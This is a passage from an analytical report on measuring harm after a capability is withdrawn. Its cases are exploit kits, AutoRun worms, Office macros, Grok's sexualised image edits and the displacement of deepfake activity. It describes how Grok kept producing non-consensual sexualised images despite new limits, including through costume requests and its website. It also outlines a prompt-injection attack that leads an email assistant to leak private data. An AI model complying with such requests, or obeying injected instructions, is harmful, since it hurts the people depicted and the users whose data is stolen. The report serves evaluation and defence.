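4. Count the legitimate use that people lost.

The comparison group gives an estimate of what would have happened without the withdrawal. Suppose infections fall from 100 to 40 among people who lost a feature, and from 100 to 80 among people who kept it. The first group would probably have had about 80 infections if it had kept the feature, so the withdrawal prevented about 40 infections rather than the full drop of 60.

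Companies also tend to publish whichever figure they already collect, which may not measure harm at all.

| Measure | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts blocked | Malicious pages that security software stops | It rises when attackers try harder, and it leaves out the attacks that nobody detected |
| Use of the capability | Images that a chatbot makes in a day | It combines harmless and harmful use |
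| Harm done | Computers infected, or people whose data a thief took | Victims may not know, so the count is usually too low |

Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for its new Fable 5 classifier, for example, measures blocked attempts and not harm.

### Attacks through Java and Flash

Most of the evidence on plugins comes from security companies, which count the attacks they detect. Many of those attacks came from exploit kits, ready-made packages that criminals planted on websites. A kit identified each visitor's browser and plugins and chose the attack most likely to succeed, according to Recorded Future's *New Kit, Same Player*. Criminals needed little programming skill to use a kit because they supplied only the program they wanted to install, such as ransomware.

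Attacks through Java fell first. Microsoft (2016) reported that Java applets made up almost half of its detections of malicious objects on web pages in some quarters of 2014, but a negligible share by the end of 2015. Exploit kits declined soon afterwards. Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* (2017) gives counts from the security firm Trend Micro, and another firm, Proofpoint, tracked the fall month by month in Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?*

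| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit attacks, Trend Micro | 27 million in 2015 | 8.8 million in 2016 |
| Exploit kit activity, Proofpoint | Peak in January 2016 | 94% lower by May 2016 |
| Flash flaws among the ten that criminals exploited most, Recorded Future | 8 in 2015 | 6 in 2016 and 3 in 2017 |

These are large falls, but browsers' restrictions on plugins can explain only part of them. Several changes affected Java over the same period. From January 2014 Java required applets to carry a digital signature by default, and later that year Internet Explorer began to block out-of-date ActiveX controls. Chrome turned off NPAPI in April 2015, and Microsoft's new Edge browser never supported Java. All of these were restrictions or removals, so withdrawal in the broad sense probably caused most of the fall, though the figures don't show which step mattered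 most.

The case for Flash is weaker because of the timing. Exploit kit activity had fallen 94% by May 2016, but Chrome didn't start asking users for permission to run Flash until late that year. Something else must have caused most of the early fall. Dark Reading points to arrests and a shortage of new flaws. The security firm Infoblox found that just four kits accounted for 96% of activity at the end of 2015, a figure Proofpoint also gives. Two of the four, Angler and Nuclear, shut down during 2016. A few criminals quitting could therefore have caused a collapse that looked like a change across the whole web.

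Global Security Mag's *Are Exploit Kits Doomed?* reports that in March 2016 a researcher at the security firm F-Secure predicted that browsers would drop Flash and that exploit kit makers would find it useless by the spring of 2017. A forecast is better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. He was roughly right about the outcome, but the kits collapsed before the browser changes he predicted had taken effect.

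Automatic updates are another plausible explanation. Microsoft found that in the first half of 2011, 90% of infections through software flaws exploited a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than a year earlier. Faster updates could have prevented most of those infections without removing anything, and both browsers and Flash moved towards automatic updates in these years. The security company Palo Alto Networks also mentions a falling number of vulnerable browsers and more active disruption by security researchers.

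Browser makers unintentionally made a better test possible by removing NPAPI at different times. Chrome dropped it in September 2015 and Firefox kept it until March 2017, so for 18 months many people used each kind of browser on otherwise similar computers. Comparing infections through Java in the two groups would have separated the effect of removal from the effect of the arrests, which reduced the risk for both groups. The totals above can't be used for this comparison because they combine all browsers.

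Some attackers moved to other targets. Microsoft observed that Flash took over from Java as a main target. By 2017, seven of the ten most exploited flaws were in Microsoft products, which Recorded Future thinks was mainly because fewer people used Flash, partly because Chrome blocked it by default. That ranking covers phishing (fraudulent messages) as well as exploit kits. Because it always lists ten flaws, it can show what attackers preferred but not whether they attacked less. Palo Alto Networks' *Decline in Rig Exploit Kit* describes two large criminal campaigns that stopped using kits altogether in 2017. Attacks through kits clearly became rarer, but the evidence doesn't establish how much total harm fell.

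### AutoRun and infected USB sticks

Microsoft had a cleaner test with AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program when someone plugged in a USB stick. Worms, malicious programs that copy themselves between computers, used it to spread. Windows 7 already limited the feature, and Windows XP users were nearly ten times as likely as Windows 7 users to catch one of these worms, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Windows Update Targets AutoRun Worms*.

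In February 2011 Microsoft sent an update to Windows XP and Vista that stopped them from offering to run programs on USB sticks. The update only restricted the feature, since CDs and DVDs could still start programs. By May, Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free program that finds and deletes common malware, was finding 59% fewer infections per scanned computer on XP than in 2010, and 74% fewer on Vista (Microsoft, 2011). These figures measure harm much more directly than a count of blocked attacks would, because they count computers that a worm had actually infected.

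Two groups of computers did not change in February, so they could be compared with those that did. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* and Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* report the results by Windows version.

| Version of Windows | What changed in February 2011 | Infections through AutoRun |
|---|---|---|
| XP Service Pack 3 | Received the update | Down 62% |
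| Vista Service Pack 1 | Received the update | Down 68% |
| Vista Service Pack 2 | Received the update | Down 82% |
| XP Service Pack 2 | Nothing, because Microsoft no longer supported it | Little change |
| Windows 7 | Nothing, because it already had the limits | Little change |

If worms had been declining for another reason, such as arrests or better antivirus software, infections should also have fallen on the older version of XP. They barely fell, so the update probably caused most of the decline.

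The comparison groups were imperfect. People still running an unsupported version of XP may have been careless in other ways, and Windows 7 already had so few infections that the number could not fall much. Worms also spread between computers, so protecting some machines exposes the others to fewer infected USB sticks. This would make the update look less effective than it was.

The bigger gap is that the table covers only malware that spread through AutoRun, so a criminal's switch to email would look like a success. Microsoft attributed 45% of malware infections in the first half of 2011 to tricking the user, which a limit on USB sticks does not prevent. It also attributed more than a third to AutoRun, but part of that period came before the update, and some computers never received it.

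### Macros in downloaded Office files

Security companies did well at measuring how far attackers switched from Office macros to other methods, but they hardly measured harm at all. A macro is a small program inside a document or spreadsheet. Businesses use macros to automate routine work, and criminals sent them in email attachments to install malware. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable an old type of Excel macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would block the main type, VBA, in files from the internet.

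Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* compares the attacks the company saw in October 2021 and June 2022. Use of macros fell by about 66%. Use of ISO files (copies of whole disks) rose by more than 150%, and use of LNK files (Windows shortcuts) rose by 1,675%, according to Information Security Buzz. Attackers can use either type of file to get around the block on macros.

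The 1,675% rise is less alarming than it sounds, because an increase from 4 campaigns to 71 would produce it. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns using VBA macros fell from just under 70 in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022. Security Affairs' *Threat actors use new attack techniques after Microsoft blocked macros by default* puts the combined rise for the three replacement types (ISO, LNK and RAR, a compressed archive) at nearly 175%.

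Other companies saw the same shift. Wixey, writing for the security firm Sophos, describes fewer detections of Office files alongside attacks using archives and disk images, including obscure formats that may be harder for security products to inspect. The security group Cisco Talos saw attackers move from macros to other attachments. Talos says Microsoft introduced its block around June 2022, soon withdrew it, and restored it by the end of July.

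Most of the fall that Proofpoint measured came before the VBA block was permanently in place. Attackers seem to have reacted to the announcement, as well as to the earlier limit on Excel macros. A company that starts measuring its baseline on the day it withdraws a capability could miss such a fall and conclude that nothing changed.

None of these counts shows whether fewer people ended up with malware. Opening a disk image and then clicking a shortcut inside it takes more steps than opening a document, so each attack may have succeeded less often. If so, the block did some good even though attackers kept sending files. To find out, someone would have had to count infections from all kinds of attachment, as Microsoft's removal tool did for AutoRun.

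### Grok's image editing

Probably the best-measured withdrawal of an AI capability followed a scandal over Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In December 2025 users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. A newspaper article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) reports more than 4.4 million Grok images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

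That count includes harmless pictures, so it measures use rather than harm. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which 23,000 probably showed minors.

X first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* reports that the company would also block such images in countries where they are illegal.

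AI Forensics, a European research group, collected 20,000 of Grok's public images between 25 December and 1 January, without searching for any particular content. People wore minimal clothing in 53% of them. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%, according to the group's *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

This is good evidence that what Grok posted on X changed rapidly, but the cause is less clear. The second sample dates from before or during the 14 January announcement, so the fall came mostly from the subscription rule, from filters X had already added quietly, or from users losing interest in a joke. There was no comparison group to separate these causes. Some people shown in swimsuits may also have agreed to the pictures, so the share is only a rough measure of abuse.

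X could have measured how much harmless use the subscription rule blocked. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and almost all afterwards. If the other 78% had the same mix of content, about 37% of Grok's earlier images on X did not show people in minimal clothing and were made by users who then lost the feature. Many of those images were presumably harmless. Subscribers kept the capability, and AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the function.

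### Tests of whether Grok's limits held

Counting public posts could not show what Grok did in private chats. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and each other in clothes and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* has the full results.

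| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so the limits were failing for some reason other than chatbots being unable to refuse them.

Reuters could not tell why Grok's rate fell between the two rounds. A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed, so it is weak evidence of improvement. Test success rates also don't measure how many people make such requests. Reuters agreed that Grok's public account had stopped producing images in the large numbers seen earlier, even though the chatbot still complied in most of the tests.

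Other tests found specific gaps. The Verge found that people in the UK could still use free accounts to undress women in photographs, according to TechSpot. In a later test, a reporter for The Verge found that Grok readily undressed him, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. People could also get around the limits on X by using Grok's own website. AI Forensics found in January that people used the site to make far more explicit material, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that the problem continued.

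Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) later ran the largest study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collecting about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They used ten accounts to check Grok's replies at random times of day, which gave a roughly random sample. In 50,041 of the conversations, Grok had made an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as possible abuse, and a person checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding requests in which users appeared to be asking for pictures of themselves lowers the figure to 2.94%.

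This 3% is not directly comparable with the 53% from December because the two studies counted different things. AI Forensics counted people in minimal clothing, while Fontana and colleagues counted cases in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. Fontana and colleagues had no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell.

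Their results do show how people got past limits that supposedly covered everyone. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a specific request to swap clothes for swimwear, which X had promised to stop, while 28.4% involved a request for a particular costume, such as a bunny or nurse outfit. One conversation could count towards both figures. Users may have moved from bikinis to costumes because of the filter, but this is a guess without a count from December.

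The confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for about a fifth of the cases. Blocking those nine might have prevented more harm than adjusting the filter again, unless they opened new accounts.

Regulators have been slower than the researchers. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X announced its new limits. Ofcom, the British media regulator, welcomed the limits but kept its investigation open. By October it had found that some users who had not proved their age could still reach pornography on X, and X had since changed its systems. Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had met its duties on illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. In December, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the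 EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) still treated the case as a test of whether the EU would enforce its existing rules.

### Where deepfake activity went after a site closed

Nobody seems to have tracked where Grok's blocked users went. The closest evidence comes from the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large website for sharing fake sexual images and videos. It shut down in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent.

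Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for displacement to three other sites. On each site, they compared the deepfake category with a synthetic control, a weighted average of unrelated categories that had closely followed the deepfake category before the closure. They then repeated the calculation for each unrelated category to check whether equally large gaps appeared where the closure should have had no effect.

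| Site | Weekly posts above the comparison | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests board | 3,294 | Largest of 10 categories |
| Website A, deepfake section | 737 | Largest of 27 categories |
| Website B, AI-generated category | 103 | Largest of 51 categories |

The researchers left two sites unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. Two other categories on Website B, for fakes and celebrities, showed no significant change.

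The study is strong evidence that the closure and the new law together did not reduce this activity on the remaining sites. It is weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes users caused the increases. MrDeepfakes averaged roughly 130 posts a week (48,734 over about seven years), and weekly posts on Website A alone rose by more than five times that number. Better AI tools probably caused some of the growth, and they would have increased posting about deepfakes without affecting the comparison categories. Activity on Website A had also begun to rise in March, before the vote. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the law or reacted to new British rules.

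Counting posts still only approximates the harm to the people in the pictures. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, started with possible victims instead and searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images still online. Most were linked by other evidence, such as a page advertising a tool to make such an image. The search took place before the EU's ban on nudification apps began this month, so repeating it in a year would give a useful comparison.

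### How few AI withdrawals have measurements

Published before-and-after figures on harm are rare for AI products. The studies of Replika and GPT-4o measured how users reacted to a loss, not whether withdrawal reduced harm. There is no public data on where minors went after Character.AI banned them from open-ended chat. Meta and Google explained their quick withdrawals of image tools but apparently published no counts of harmful images. Even for Grok, the only repeated measurement of public images covers less than three weeks and has no comparison group.

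Part of the reason is that the company holds the records. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data through an EU legal procedure for researchers. X refused, so they had to collect it with accounts that probably broke X's rules. Companies may also see little advantage in precisely measuring a harm if the figure could appear in a lawsuit, although those that run their own models already receive every request.

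### A measurement plan for an email assistant

A hypothetical assistant reads a user's email and can open web pages. Attackers use prompt injection to make it send out private data in a web address. The company decides that the assistant may no longer open live web pages once it has read any email. Before announcing the change, the company could write down the following plan.

- **Harm.** The company counts sessions in which private data reached someone the user had not chosen, per million sessions. Users rarely notice such thefts, so software searches outgoing data for text from the inbox. Reviewers then check each match without knowing whether the account has the new limit.
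- **Baseline.** The company counts for eight weeks, ending before the announcement, because attackers may react to the news.
- **Comparison.** It picks half of its business customers at random to receive the limit first, and the others follow four weeks later. Choosing whole companies instead of individual users keeps colleagues who share messages in the same group.
- **Displacement.** It counts thefts through every route, including sent emails, calendar invitations and shared files. It also asks a sample of users whether they now paste their email into another company's assistant.
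- **Lost use.** It checks what share of ordinary tasks the assistant completes in each group, and asks people with unfinished tasks what the failure cost them.
- **Failure.** The withdrawal fails if total thefts are less than 50% below those in the comparison group, or if the share of unfinished tasks rises by more than five percentage points.

Leaving half the customers exposed for four weeks is acceptable only for a moderate risk. If attackers were already stealing data on a large scale, the company should protect everyone immediately and accept a weaker comparison, such as one with the trend before the withdrawal.

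Suppose the plan produces these results, in thefts per million sessions.

| Group and route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limited accounts, through web pages | 40 | 4 |
| Limited accounts, through other routes | 10 | 26 |
| Limited accounts, total | 50 | 30 |
| Comparison accounts, total | 50 | 45 |

A company that looked only at web pages would report a 90% fall in thefts. Total thefts fell from 50 to 30 per million sessions, but they would probably have fallen to 45 without the limit, so the limit prevented a third of those 45. With 5 million sessions in each group, the company would be comparing 150 thefts with the limit to 225 without it. If the thefts were independent of each other, the true reduction, allowing for chance, would lie between about 18% and 46%. With only 100,000 sessions in each group, the company would be comparing about three thefts with four or five, which is too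 few to support a conclusion.

This withdrawal failed by the standard set in advance. Restoring the web tool would make things worse, since the limit did prevent some thefts. The company should instead find out which other route attackers moved to, restrict that one as well, and repeat the count.
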